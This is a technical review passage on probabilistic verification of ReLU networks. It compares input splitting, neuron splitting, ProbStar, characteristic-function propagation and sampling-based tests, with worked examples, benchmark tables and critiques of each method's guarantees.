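Wang and Tsiotras use sampling to establish the ground truth on the small networks but do not include it as a baseline, although it would have been a strong one. Their neuron-splitting certificates also have a sampling risk in practice, usually below 1 in 10,000, because they estimate the probability of each piece from 100,000 samples. For a network that rarely fails, sampling alone would certify ε = 0.05 at a risk of 1 in 10,000 with 180 safe runs.

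Li and colleagues measure looseness by computing both a lower and an upper bound on the failure probability. On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, their bounds are between 0.015 and 0.076 apart. For one network, the failure probability lies between 2.8% and 7.7%, so the upper bound is less than three times the true value. For another, it lies between 0 and 1.5%. The upper bound is lower there, but given these figures, it could be nearly exact or a thousand times too high.

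With nine inputs, on a controller that lands a rocket, the distance between the bounds grows to between 0.08 and 0.65. ProbStar, a verifier for ReLU networks that enumerates their linear regions, does worse on the same problems, at 0.36 to 0.83. ProbStar needs no relaxation. Its looseness comes from discarding pieces of the problem whose probability is below a threshold, which both methods do to save time. The upper bound counts these pieces as possible failures. The threshold for the rocket controller is 0.001, so ProbStar must have discarded more than 800 pieces on the problem with a distance of 0.83. None of these comparisons includes the dual methods, so it is still unknown how loose those are relative to PROVEN or to sampling on the same trained network.

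## Whether splitting the input space can tighten analytic bounds

Linear bounds on a network get tighter as the region they cover shrinks. A verifier can therefore use more computing time to get tighter bounds, by splitting the input space into cells, bounding the network on each cell separately and adding up the results. With only a few inputs, this removes most of the relaxation gap, but the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

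### A network that computes |x|

The function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is a network with one input and two hidden neurons. Let X be uniform on [−1, 1], and call the output safe if it is at most 0.75. The margin is 0.75 − |x|, and the output is unsafe with probability p = 0.25.

Over the whole interval, each neuron's input ranges from −1 to 1. The upper lines that Fast-Lin and CROWN use are (1 + x)/2 for the first neuron and (1 − x)/2 for the second, which add up to 1 for every x. The relaxation therefore gives only the bound |x| ≤ 1, so the linear lower bound on the margin is −0.25 everywhere. The certified probability of safety is 0, and no tail bound can improve it.

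We now split the interval at zero. On [0, 1], the first neuron is always active and the second always inactive, so the margin is exactly 0.75 − x. The probability that X falls in this half and is safe is 0.375. The other half contributes the same, so the total is 0.75, the exact probability that X is safe.

### Branch and bound

Boetius and colleagues automate the cutting with branch and bound, a standard search method in optimisation. The algorithm keeps a list of undecided cells, which at first contains only the whole input space, and repeats four steps:

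1. Take the undecided cell with the largest probability, or a batch of such cells to process in parallel.
2. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the margin over the cell, for example with CROWN.
3. If the lower bound is nonnegative, add the cell's probability to a running total P_safe. If the upper bound is negative, add it to P_unsafe.
4. Otherwise, cut the cell in two along one coordinate and put both halves back on the list.

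At every moment,

P_unsafe ≤ p ≤ 1 − P_safe,

and the gap between the two bounds is the total probability of the undecided cells. The user can stop at any time and keep valid bounds on both sides.

In the |x| example, two rounds of halving prove that [−0.5, 0.5] is safe, so p lies between 0 and 0.5. A third round lowers the upper bound to 0.25, the exact value of p. The lower bound then rises to 0.125, 0.1875 and so on, as the undecided cells next to ±0.75 halve in size, but it never reaches 0.25. This takes more cuts than the calculation above because the algorithm uses linear bounds only to classify whole cells, but the only probabilities it needs are the probabilities of boxes.

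The choice of which coordinate to split affects the speed. One rule cuts the longest side, while another, called BaBSB, tries every cut with fast interval arithmetic and picks the most promising one. Li and colleagues sample inputs in the cell, favour those whose outputs lie near the edge of the safe set, and fit a regression tree to them, whose leaves become the new cells. Since CROWN still has to prove each cell safe or unsafe, a misleading sample wastes time but cannot invalidate the bounds. Li and colleagues report speedups of up to ten times over basic branch and bound.

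The same procedure handles statements about several probabilities. If a hiring network accepts between 41% and 44% of disadvantaged applicants and between 50% and 52% of advantaged ones, the ratio of the first rate to the second lies between 0.79 and 0.88. The ratio could be above or below the required 0.8, so the algorithm refines both pairs of bounds and checks again.

### The probability of a cell

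If the coordinates of X are independent, the probability of a box is a product of one-dimensional probabilities. For Gaussian noise with standard deviations σᵢ, a box with sides [aᵢ, bᵢ] has probability

Πᵢ [Φ((bᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ) − Φ((aᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)].

Correlated Gaussian noise with covariance Σ = AAᵀ has no such formula, but it can be written as X = μ + AZ, where Z is a vector of independent standard normal variables. Boetius and colleagues therefore add this map to the front of the network and split the space of Z instead. Their method also covers discrete variables, mixtures of distributions, and Bayesian networks, which build a joint distribution from conditional ones. If the inputs must satisfy linear constraints, the method bounds the conditional probability as a ratio of two probabilities.

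For an unbounded coordinate, the algorithm cuts at 0, then at 1, 2, 4 and so on, until the remaining tail is too improbable to matter. Li and colleagues start from a bounded box that contains more than 99.999% of the probability. Their upper bound on p cannot fall below the probability outside that box, but this limit matters only for very small ε.

Boetius and colleagues do not account for rounding errors in these sums, so their bounds are rigorous only in exact arithmetic. They consider it possible to account for these errors.

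### When the two bounds meet

Boetius and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to p under four conditions. The bounds on the margin must become exact as a cell shrinks to a point, which holds for interval arithmetic and CROWN. The algorithm must eventually cut every coordinate and process every cell with positive probability. Finally, the margin must equal zero with probability 0.

The last condition can fail because a ReLU network may be constant over a whole region. If the margin is exactly zero there, slightly loose bounds fall on both sides of zero however small the cells are, so the region stays undecided. Requiring a tiny positive margin instead usually solves the problem.

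Convergence also means that the algorithm eventually decides whether p ≤ ε, unless p = ε. The theorem does not bound the running time, and it does not cover BaBSB, the splitting rule that Boetius and colleagues use in their experiments because it is fastest. Using the longest-side rule for every k-th cut restores the guarantee and slows the algorithm only slightly.

### Results with few inputs

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The table shows bounds on the failure probability under uniform inputs for one safety property. The true values come from an exact counter by Marzari and colleagues.

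| Network | Bounds after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | True value | Time for exact count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8.8 hours |
| N4,9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12.4 hours |
| N5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4.6 hours |

After an hour on a desktop computer without a GPU, the upper bound was about 1.2 times the true value for two networks and twice the true value for the third. The exact counter ran on faster hardware. In another test, which perturbed only two of the five inputs, the method took 21 seconds on average, compared with a reported 33 minutes for SpaceScanner, an earlier verifier.

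Boetius and colleagues also built a benchmark to find the method's limits. The method must check whether networks that predict income from US census data treat men and women alike. The networks take one to eight personal attributes as inputs. With a hidden layer of ten neurons, the method solved each case with up to seven inputs in less than 30 minutes, but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight. With four inputs, the running time hardly changed when the network had a layer of 10,000 neurons or ten layers of ten neurons each. However, the larger networks did not predict income any better, so their decision boundaries may have been no more complicated.

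### Why the number of cells grows with the input dimension

The undecided cells lie mainly along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. With n inputs, this boundary has n − 1 dimensions, so about h^(−(n−1)) cells of side h touch it. Their total probability is roughly proportional to h, so halving the gap between the bounds multiplies the number of cells by 2^(n−1). This factor is 16 for five inputs, 256 for nine and 2⁷⁸³ for a 784-pixel digit image.

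The ACAS Xu results are broadly consistent with this estimate. An hour is 360 times as long as ten seconds, so with five inputs the gap should shrink by a factor of 360^(1/4), or 4.4. The observed factors are 4.4 for N4,3, 16 for N4,9 and 5.4 for N5,8. At the estimated rate, narrowing the gap by a further factor of ten would take 10,000 hours, more than a year.

In the linear example with 784 inputs, no choice of boxes can avoid this growth. Take the uniform version and measure the noise in units of r, so that each pixel's noise lies between −1 and 1. The output is safe when the average noise is at least −0.0825. A box is entirely safe only if its lowest corner is safe, so the lower ends aᵢ of its sides must also average at least −0.0825. The probability of the box is at most the product of the factors (1 − aᵢ)/2, which for a given average is largest when all the aᵢ are equal. Every safe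 box therefore has probability at most

(1.0825/2)⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁻²⁰⁹.

Certifying even p ≤ 0.5 would take more than 10²⁰⁸ boxes, whereas Chernoff's bound certifies 0.033% for the same margin without any cuts.

For Gaussian noise, rotating the coordinates so that one axis points along w would solve the linear problem with a few cuts. A nonlinear margin has no single direction w to align with, which was also the difficulty in choosing how to stretch an ellipsoid.

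The running times in Wang and Tsiotras's tests suggest that input splitting also achieves almost nothing on trained image classifiers. They ran the method of Boetius and colleagues on 22 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of two minutes per image. On the MNIST network with two layers of 256 neurons, the method settled a third of the images, and the average time over all images was 80.02 seconds. The unsettled two thirds, at 120 seconds each, account for 80 of those seconds. The same subtraction leaves only hundredths of a second for every other network. The method therefore either settled an image almost at once, presumably because the initial region was already provably safe, or ran out of time. On ACAS Xu, by contrast, it spent about 6.5 seconds on each problem it settled.

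### Splitting on neurons

Wang and Tsiotras split the input space by the sign of a neuron's input instead of the value of a coordinate. The neuron is active in one piece and inactive in the other, so its ReLU is linear in both. Boetius and colleagues had called this approach promising because the best worst-case verifiers use it, but warned that the resulting pieces are not boxes and that finding their probabilities takes a lot of computation.

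In the |x| example, splitting on the first neuron while keeping the original upper line for the second raises the certified probability from 0 to 0.5. For x ≥ 0, the output is at most x + (1 − x)/2 = (1 + x)/2, which guarantees safety up to x = 0.5. This piece contributes 0.25, and the other piece contributes the same. Splitting on the second neuron as well gives the exact probability, 0.75.

In deeper layers, the boundary of a piece is generally not flat, because a neuron's input depends on earlier ReLUs. The method therefore replaces each sign condition with a linear one. For the lower bound on the probability of safety, it requires the lower linear function of each active neuron to be nonnegative, the upper linear function of each inactive neuron to be negative, and the lower linear function of the margin to be positive. Every input that meets these conditions lies in the piece and is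 safe. For the upper bound, the method swaps the lower and upper functions. Each bound is the probability that X satisfies a list of linear inequalities.

Once every neuron in a piece has a fixed sign, no relaxation is needed and the two bounds are equal. A network has finitely many neurons, so splitting on neurons always finishes, whereas input splitting may only converge in the limit. Splitting on neurons produces at most 2ᵏ pieces for k unstable neurons, regardless of the number of inputs. The linear example has no neurons, so it needs no cuts.

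One strategy works forward from the first layer, so each cut falls on a neuron whose input is already an exact linear function within the piece. This works well for fully connected networks. For convolutional networks, which may have tens of thousands of neurons in one layer, it is better to estimate which neuron most affects the bound on the margin. The second strategy does this but skips a neuron if the linear functions are too likely to leave its sign undetermined. On convolutional networks, it needed up to 100 times fewer cuts than the first.

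The next table gives further results from the same tests, on benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2025, the annual competition for network verifiers. It shows the share of problems settled and the average time, which includes problems that timed out. The results for neuron splitting are those of the better strategy.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Splitting the input space | Splitting on neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 100%, 0.08 s | 95%, 21 s |
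| Cersyve (control tasks) | 2–5 | 92%, 20 s | 100%, 9 s |
| SafeNLP (text classification) | 30 | 42%, 74 s | 99.8%, 1 s |
| Collins RUL (remaining useful life) | 400–800 | 94%, 9 s | 97%, 5 s |
| ReLU-splitter, MNIST | 784 | 19%, 98 s | 100%, 2 s |
| CORA | 784–3,072 | 17%, 99 s | 59%, 61 s |

Input splitting is competitive up to about five inputs but falls far behind by 30 inputs. The Collins networks are an exception only because their problems are easy, and PROVEN settles 92% of them without any splitting.

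The largest fully connected networks in these tests have ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. For this architecture, neuron splitting settled all 30 CIFAR-10 images, in seven seconds on average, but only 57% of the MNIST images. These results depend on the very small noise in the tests. A neuron is unstable only if the noise can change the sign of its input, so larger noise makes more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron can double the number of pieces.

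### What the pieces cost to measure

Boetius and colleagues correctly warned that probabilities can take a lot of computation. For Gaussian noise, the probability that a list of linear inequalities all hold is a multidimensional integral, which is slow to compute accurately when the list is long. Wang and Tsiotras therefore resort to sampling.

The formula for the sampling risk adds up the variances of the separate estimates. With 100,000 samples per estimate and δ = 0.0001, a single piece must exceed the required 95% by about 0.3 percentage points. If the probability is spread over many small pieces, the total must exceed it by about 1.3 points, and no failure level below about 1.4% can be certified. More samples, or one common sample for all the pieces, would lower this limit. The formula also treats the set of pieces as fixed, although the algorithm uses the estimates to decide when to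 stop.

A more basic objection to sampling at this stage is that running the network on the same inputs would show directly how often the output is safe, without a relaxation or any cuts. The sampled estimate measures how often a random input lands in a region that the verifier has proved safe. To keep the advantage of an analytic bound, neuron splitting needs a rigorous way to compute the probability of each piece.

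### Probabilistic star sets

ProbStar, the verifier that lost accuracy on the rocket controller by discarding improbable pieces, also cuts on neurons. But it follows every piece through the network instead of stopping when the bounds are tight enough. Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, defines a probabilistic star as the set of points

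c + Vα with Cα ≤ d,

where α is a Gaussian vector, c is the centre, and the columns of V are directions. The probability of the star is the probability that α satisfies Cα ≤ d.

A linear layer with weights W and bias b changes c to Wc + b and V to WV, and leaves the inequalities unchanged. A ReLU whose input can have either sign divides the star in two. Each half gains one inequality that fixes the sign, and the inactive half has that coordinate set to zero. At the output, a final inequality requires the margin to be negative, and p is the sum of the probabilities of the resulting stars.

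If α is uniform instead of Gaussian, the |x| network produces two stars with positive probability, whose outputs are α and −α. The unsafe part of each star has probability 1/8, so p = 0.25.

If the verifier keeps every star, the only error is in the final Gaussian integrals, which again require numerical methods when there are many inequalities. But the number of stars can double at each unstable neuron, and the construction works only for piecewise linear activations such as the ReLU. Li and colleagues split the input space instead, so they can use any activation that CROWN supports.

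### Characteristic functions

Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions*, avoid cutting altogether by following the distribution itself through the layers. The characteristic function of a random vector X is

φ_X(t) = E[exp(i t·X)],

where i is the imaginary unit. It exists for every distribution, so the method does not need a finite mean, variance or moment generating function. This makes it applicable to heavy-tailed noise, for which Chebyshev's and Chernoff's bounds may not exist.

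A linear layer is easy to handle:

φ_(WX+b)(t) = exp(i t·b) φ_X(Wᵀt).

A ReLU is harder, because it moves all the probability on negative values to a single point at zero. For one neuron with input Z and density q,

φ_ReLU(Z)(t) = P(Z < 0) + ∫₀^∞ exp(itz) q(z) dz.

At the output, a Fourier inversion formula turns the characteristic function of the margin, φ_g, back into a probability. If the margin is exactly zero with probability 0, then

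p = 1/2 − (1/π) ∫₀^∞ Im φ_g(t)/t dt,

where Im denotes the imaginary part.

This formula is exact, but a computer has to cut the integral off at a finite t and evaluate it on a grid. For small p, the result is a tiny difference between two numbers close to one half, so small numerical errors matter. In the Gaussian linear example, Im φ_g(t) is exp(−t²/2) sin(4t), with the margin measured in units of σ‖w‖. Stopping at t = 3 gives about 9 in 100,000, three times the true value, and stopping at t = 2.8 gives a negative number. Integrating further fixes this example, but ReLUs create distributions with jumps or point masses, whose characteristic functions decay slowly or not at all. The result is a certificate only if it includes a proven bound on the numerical error.

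The dependence between neurons is a greater obstacle. Neurons in the same layer share their inputs, so the method would have to track a function of as many variables as the layer has neurons. A grid with 50 points per variable has about 10¹⁷ points for ten neurons. Wang and Tsiotras report that the method instead assumes the neurons in each layer to be independent, and they consider it impractical for deep and wide networks. (Tsiotras is an author of both papers.)

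Assuming that neurons are independent can overestimate the failure probability. In the |x| network, only one of the two neurons can be positive at a time. If they were independent, both would be positive a quarter of the time, and the calculated failure probability would be 30% instead of 25%. The assumption can also underestimate the probability. If the second neuron is a copy of the first, so that the output is 2·ReLU(x), and outputs above 1.5 are unsafe, the true failure probability is 12.5%, but the calculated value is 3.1%. The calculated value is therefore an estimate, even with perfect numerical integration.

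*Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) proposes a method for propagating distributions through a network without assuming independence. The method tracks lower and upper limits on the probabilities and limits on the dependence between neurons, and derives sound bounds on the probability that a linear safety condition holds. The paper leaves implementation and tests on standard benchmarks to future work.

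## What sampling costs when failures are rare

The number of samples needed depends on the failure level ε, not on the number of inputs. Safety requirements can call for failure levels of one in a million or lower, and random runs of a network provide very little information about events that rare.

### The price of a small failure level

In the zero-failure test, N safe runs certify ε with sampling risk δ = (1 − ε)ᴺ. Solving for N gives

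N = ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε)) ≈ ln(1/δ)/ε,

since −ln(1 − ε) is almost equal to ε when ε is small.

No other test that only counts safe and unsafe runs can justify the certificate with fewer runs. If N were smaller, a network whose failure probability is just above ε would produce N safe runs with probability greater than δ, so even seeing no failures would not be enough.

Sampling time depends on the network. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) report in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* that 5 billion runs of an image classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons took about 20 minutes. For a DenseNet, a convolutional network with about 2 million parameters, 5 million runs took about an hour. The table scales these times to the number of runs required for δ = 10⁻⁵.

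| ε | Safe runs required | Time, two layers of 256 | Time, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,146 | under 0.001 s | 1 s |
| 0.001 | 11,508 | 0.003 s | 8 s |
| 10⁻⁴ | 115,124 | 0.03 s | 1.4 minutes |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.15 million | 0.3 s | 14 minutes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 11.5 million | 3 s | 2.3 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 115 million | 28 s | 23 hours |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.15 billion | 5 minutes | 10 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | 11.5 billion | 46 minutes | 96 days |

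Plain sampling is therefore practical for failure rates as low as one in a billion on a small network, but on a large one the limit is nearer one in a million.

A network whose failure probability is below the required level ε can still fail the test. In the Gaussian version of the linear example, the network's failure probability is 3.2 in 100,000, and it passes about 69% of the time at ε = 0.001. At ε = 0.0001, it passes less than 3% of the time, because the 115,124 runs contain 3.6 failures on average, even though its failure probability is under a third of ε.

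### Allowing some failures

The remedy is to run the network more often and allow a few failures. This is the binomial test from scenario optimisation, which fixes the number k of allowed failures in advance. The table shows the effect in the linear example for ε = 0.0001 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Failures allowed | Runs required | Chance that the network passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 115,124 | 2.6% |
| 5 | about 225,000 | 28% |
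| 10 | about 312,000 | 60% |
| 20 | about 465,000 | 93% |

Quadrupling the number of runs turns an almost certain rejection into an almost certain pass, but the number of runs needed rises steeply as p approaches ε. If p were 90% of ε, it would take about 18 million runs to give the network an even chance of passing.

### Hoeffding's bound and the exact binomial bound

Instead of fixing k, one can run the network N times, count the failures and compute an upper bound on p from the count. The Clopper–Pearson bound does this exactly, by the same rule as the holdout method. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound:

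p ≤ k/N + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)).

Suppose 100,000 runs contain three failures, a typical result in the linear example. For δ = 10⁻⁵, the Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.019% and Hoeffding's is 0.76%, about 40 times as large.

Hoeffding's inequality is so loose here because it allows for a variance of 1/4, the largest that a variable between 0 and 1 can have. A failure indicator with p = 0.00003 has a variance of only about 0.00003. Hoeffding's bound requires ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) runs even if none fails. For ε = 0.0001, that is 576 million runs, 5,000 times as many as the exact test. Since a computer finds the exact bound immediately, there is no reason to use Hoeffding's for rare failures.

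### Sequential tests

Fixing N in advance wastes samples if the result becomes clear early. But an engineer who restarts the zero-failure test after every failure will eventually see 115,124 safe runs in a row with any network, so the sampling risk of that procedure is 100%.

Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets the engineer check the results after every run without increasing the risk of certifying an unsafe network. It compares the unacceptable failure probability ε with a smaller one, p₁, that a good network might have. Its score starts at 1. Each safe run multiplies the score by (1 − p₁)/(1 − ε), which is slightly more than 1, and each failure multiplies it by p₁/ε. The engineer certifies the network when the score reaches 1/δ.

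The expected score after the next run equals the current score if the true failure probability is ε, and is lower if the failure probability is higher. A nonnegative quantity that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ, so the certificate is valid however long the test runs.

With ε = 0.0001, δ = 10⁻⁵ and p₁ = ε/3, the rule requires 173,000 runs plus 16,500 for each failure. The network in the linear example eventually passes, after about 361,000 runs on average. A poor choice of p₁ can prolong the test or prevent a good network from passing, but it cannot make the certificate less reliable.

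### Toolboxes and conformal bounds

*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a Python toolbox with two ways to choose the sample size. Both use the signed distance from an output to the edge of the safe set, which is a margin with its sign reversed, so safe outputs have negative distances. The first is the scenario sample size for one variable. The second uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which compares the observed and true shares of outputs at or below a given distance. With N samples, the probability that these shares differ by more than η at even one distance is at most 2exp(−2Nη²).

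The first example is a small ReLU network whose inputs follow a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean or variance. The outputs should lie in a disc of radius 20,000 with probability 99.9%. For a sampling risk of 0.001, the scenario rule requires 12,510 runs, while the DKW rule with η = 0.001 requires 3,800,452. The exact zero-failure test requires only 6,905. The DKW rule's extra runs add only a statement about every distance.

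The toolbox can also resize the safe set to match the required probability. The scenario rule shrinks the disc to a radius of about 16,200, set by the single most extreme output, and the DKW rule shrinks it to about 770. The DKW disc has a weaker guarantee of only 99.8%, because it contains 99.9% of the observed outputs and the inequality must still allow for the error η. With the same 3.8 million runs, the exact binomial condition would allow about 3,600 outputs outside the disc and certify the full 99.9% at a radius of roughly 810.

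The difference matters more in the aircraft example, where a network steers a taxiing plane using noisy camera images. The plane should end up within one metre of the centreline with probability 90%. It misses this target, so the toolbox widens the permitted band by 0.9 metres under DKW and by 1.25 metres under the scenario rule. With η = 0.1, the DKW band has a guarantee of only 80%. The 381 simulations took two hours, and at that speed the 115,124 runs for ε = 0.0001 would take 25 days.

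Conformal prediction often seems to need fewer samples because its basic guarantee is only an average over possible sets of runs. It says that a new margin falls below the smallest of N sampled margins with probability at most 1/(N + 1), so 999 runs are enough for 0.1%. However, in up to 37% of sets of 999 runs, the chance that a new margin falls below the smallest sampled one exceeds 0.1%. Reducing that 37% to δ = 10⁻⁵ takes 11,508 runs, the same number as before. The average guarantee suits a system that recalibrates often, but a certificate for one fixed network needs a guarantee that holds with confidence 1 − δ for the limit actually computed.

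### Multilevel splitting

Independent runs waste most of their effort on inputs that are nowhere near failure. Multilevel splitting concentrates on inputs with low margins. As *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains, the method writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. For levels ∞ = ℓ₀ > ℓ₁ > … > ℓ_K = 0,

p = Πₖ P(g(X) < ℓₖ | g(X) < ℓₖ₋₁).

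If each factor is about 0.1, ordinary sampling can estimate it well. Webb and colleagues use an adaptive version that chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs and compute their margins.
2. Set the next level so that a tenth of the margins lie below it, or at zero if that level would be negative.
3. Multiply the running estimate of p by the share of margins below the level.
4. Discard the inputs above the level, and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
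5. Move each copy with 1,000 Metropolis–Hastings steps. Each step proposes a small random change and rejects it if the margin would rise above the level. Otherwise, it accepts with a probability that keeps the inputs distributed like X below that level.
6. Return to step 2 until the level reaches zero, or stop and report zero if the estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

In the Gaussian linear example, the first four levels are about 2.7, 1.7, 0.9 and 0.3, in units of σ‖w‖. A fraction 0.32 of the last group has a negative margin, so the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.32, or 3.2 in 100,000.

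The number of levels grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so a failure probability of one in a billion needs only nine. If every draw were exact and independent, the standard error would be about 9% of p. Plain Monte Carlo would need over 100 billion runs for the same accuracy. But each level takes 10 million runs with these settings, so splitting needs fewer runs than a zero-failure test only when p is below about one in ten million.

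| Problem | Plain Monte Carlo | Splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Car-collision network, 6 inputs | 10 billion runs, 3 minutes | 3 seconds |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, two layers of 256 | 5 billion runs, 20 minutes | a few minutes |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 5 million runs, 1 hour | 5 to 15 minutes |

The car-collision problem is the best test of reliability because exact verifiers had settled all 500 of its properties. Splitting found an unsafe input for each of the 172 properties that have one, and returned zero for the other 328. Plain Monte Carlo missed eight of the 172. The two methods' estimates agreed closely where failures were common enough for both to measure. To reach the same accuracy, Webb and colleagues needed more Metropolis–Hastings steps for colour images than for digits.

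### What splitting guarantees

An unsafe input found by splitting proves that the network can fail, but the estimate of p is not an upper bound. Webb and colleagues note that the estimate is unbiased if the sampling at each level is perfect and the margin has a continuous distribution, but an unbiased estimate can still be too low. Anderson and Sojoudi therefore object that the method does not formally certify anything.

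*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns splitting into a hypothesis test and derives guarantees for finite sample sizes. For example, one version keeps J inputs and repeatedly replaces the one with the highest margin with a new draw that has a lower margin. If the draws are exact, the number of replacements before all J inputs are unsafe has a Poisson distribution with mean J·ln(1/p). Many replacements are therefore evidence of a small p.

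For J = 100 and p = 10⁻⁹, the mean number of replacements is 2,072. Certifying ε = 10⁻⁹ after about 2,270 replacements has a sampling risk of 10⁻⁵. A network has an even chance of passing this test if p is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. With 1,000 steps per replacement, the test takes 2.3 million runs instead of 11.5 billion.

This calculation is exact for any J, however small, but it assumes exact draws from below the current level, and a finite number of Metropolis–Hastings steps provides only approximate ones. Suppose a network has a broad region where the margin falls almost to zero, and a separate pocket with probability 10⁻⁶ where it is negative. None of 10,000 initial inputs is likely to lie in the pocket, and small moves cannot reach it if the margins in between are high. The inputs all gather in the broad region, and the algorithm reports a failure probability of zero. A zero-failure test with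 11.5 million independent runs would almost certainly find the pocket.

Splitting thus needs fewer runs because it assumes that falling margins lead to the failures. The results on the collision network support this assumption for six inputs. In another experiment, Webb and colleagues estimate probabilities as low as e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, where no independent check is possible. They suggest using gradients to explore the input space faster, and Tit, Furon and Rousset develop a method of this kind in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*. Better exploration makes the search less likely to miss a pocket of failures, but it still can.

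### Finding safe regions by sampling

The methods so far produce only a single number, while ε-ProVe, by Marzari and colleagues, also shows where the safe inputs are. It divides the input space into boxes, as branch and bound does, but classifies each box by sampling. It labels a box safe if all 3,500 random inputs from it are safe, and unsafe if all are unsafe. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and tests each half the same way, down to a minimum size.

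The guarantee comes from Wilks's 1942 theory of tolerance limits. With probability 1 − Rᴺ, at least a fraction R of all future values will be no lower than the smallest of N sampled ones. This is the zero-failure test with ε = 1 − R. Marzari and colleagues choose R = 99.5%, so up to 0.5% of a "safe" box may be unsafe. They have 99.9% confidence that this limit holds for all the returned boxes together.

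The table shows some of their results. Its last column adds the 0.5% allowance to give the certified bound on the failure probability for uniform inputs.

| Network | Safe boxes | Share of inputs in safe boxes | Safe share by exact count or 1 million samples | Certified bound on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, first model | 335 | 78.5% | 79.1% | 21.9% |
| Two inputs, second model | 251 | 43.7% | 44.5% | 56.5% |
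| Robot navigation, 22 inputs | 545 | 64.7% | 67.6% | 35.6% |
| ACAS Xu 2.1, 5 inputs | 2,462 | 97.5% | 99.25% | 3.0% |
| ACAS Xu 3.3, 5 inputs | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |

On the two-input networks, ε-ProVe took less than half a second, compared with more than three hours for the exact count. It is less useful when only a bound on p is needed. On ACAS Xu 2.1, a million direct samples took 0.6 seconds and gave an unsafe share of about 0.75%, while ε-ProVe took 27 seconds and certified a bound of 3.0%. Its advantage is that it also maps the safe regions, which an engineer could use to decide where to retrain the network.

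Strictly, the confidence calculation should count every box tested, not only those returned, because any test could wrongly label a box safe. Taking 3,500 samples per box is enough to keep 99.9% confidence across about 41,600 tests, so counting only the returned boxes probably does not affect the published results.

A second guarantee, that the boxes cover most of the safe inputs, is much weaker than it appears. It requires hⁿ > 1 − R, where h is the smallest permitted side of a box as a fraction of the input range. With R = 99.5% and five inputs, h must exceed 0.35. If the safe inputs can be divided into boxes with sides of at least kh, the guaranteed share is ((k − 2)/k)ⁿ. No side can exceed the whole range, so k is at most 2. The guaranteed share is therefore zero, and the good coverage in the table is an empirical result.

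### Sampled ranges inside an analytic bound

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* replaces CROWN's proven ranges with sampled ones. Its method, PT-LiRPA, runs the network on random inputs from the box, uses the smallest and largest values each neuron receives as its range, and leaves the rest of CROWN unchanged.

The weaker of the paper's two guarantees uses tolerance limits to show, with a chosen confidence, that the lower linear function is valid for at least a fraction R of the inputs. The fraction of inputs where it may fail, 1 − R, has to cover every neuron, so it grows with the network. For 2,048 neurons, 350,000 samples per neuron and 99% confidence, the paper's formula gives R = 93%. For a network with 45,000 neurons, like one in its experiments, the same sample size gives no guarantee.

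The formula is also slightly wrong because it applies a result for one end of a range to both ends. A single sample gives a range of zero width, but the formula still gives a confidence of 1 − R. Treating the two ends separately fixes this but roughly doubles the share of inputs left out.

For random noise, the same 350,000 runs can be used more simply. If the margin is nonnegative in all of them, the zero-failure test certifies p ≤ 0.0013% at 99% confidence. By contrast, the tolerance-limit version of PT-LiRPA leaves 7% of the inputs unaccounted for before it proves anything about the margin.

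The stronger guarantee aims to cover every input in the box. It widens each sampled range using extreme value theory, which describes how the smallest values in a large sample are distributed. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the two smallest values, PT-LiRPA lowers the bottom of the range by

(Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − q)^(−a) − 1),

where q is the permitted error probability and a is a shape parameter estimated from the sample. This result is asymptotic: it becomes exact only as the number of samples goes to infinity.

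A further problem is that the printed exponent is −a when it should be −1/a. Under the limiting law that the paper assumes, Y₂ is at least t times as far from the true minimum as Y₁ with probability t^(−a), so a confidence of 1 − q requires t = (1 − q)^(−1/a). When a is greater than 1 and q is small, the printed exponent makes the correction too small by a factor of about a².

The choice of q matters even more. The paper's error probabilities add up over both ends of every range, so 99% confidence for 2,048 neurons requires q to be about 2.4 in a million. For a classifier of this size, the paper reports an average correction of 8.8% of the smallest sampled value, but it uses q = 0.01. With the smaller q, the correction would be over 4,000 times as large and the ranges far too wide to be useful. The tight bounds in the experiments are therefore hard to reconcile with the stated confidence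 of 99%.

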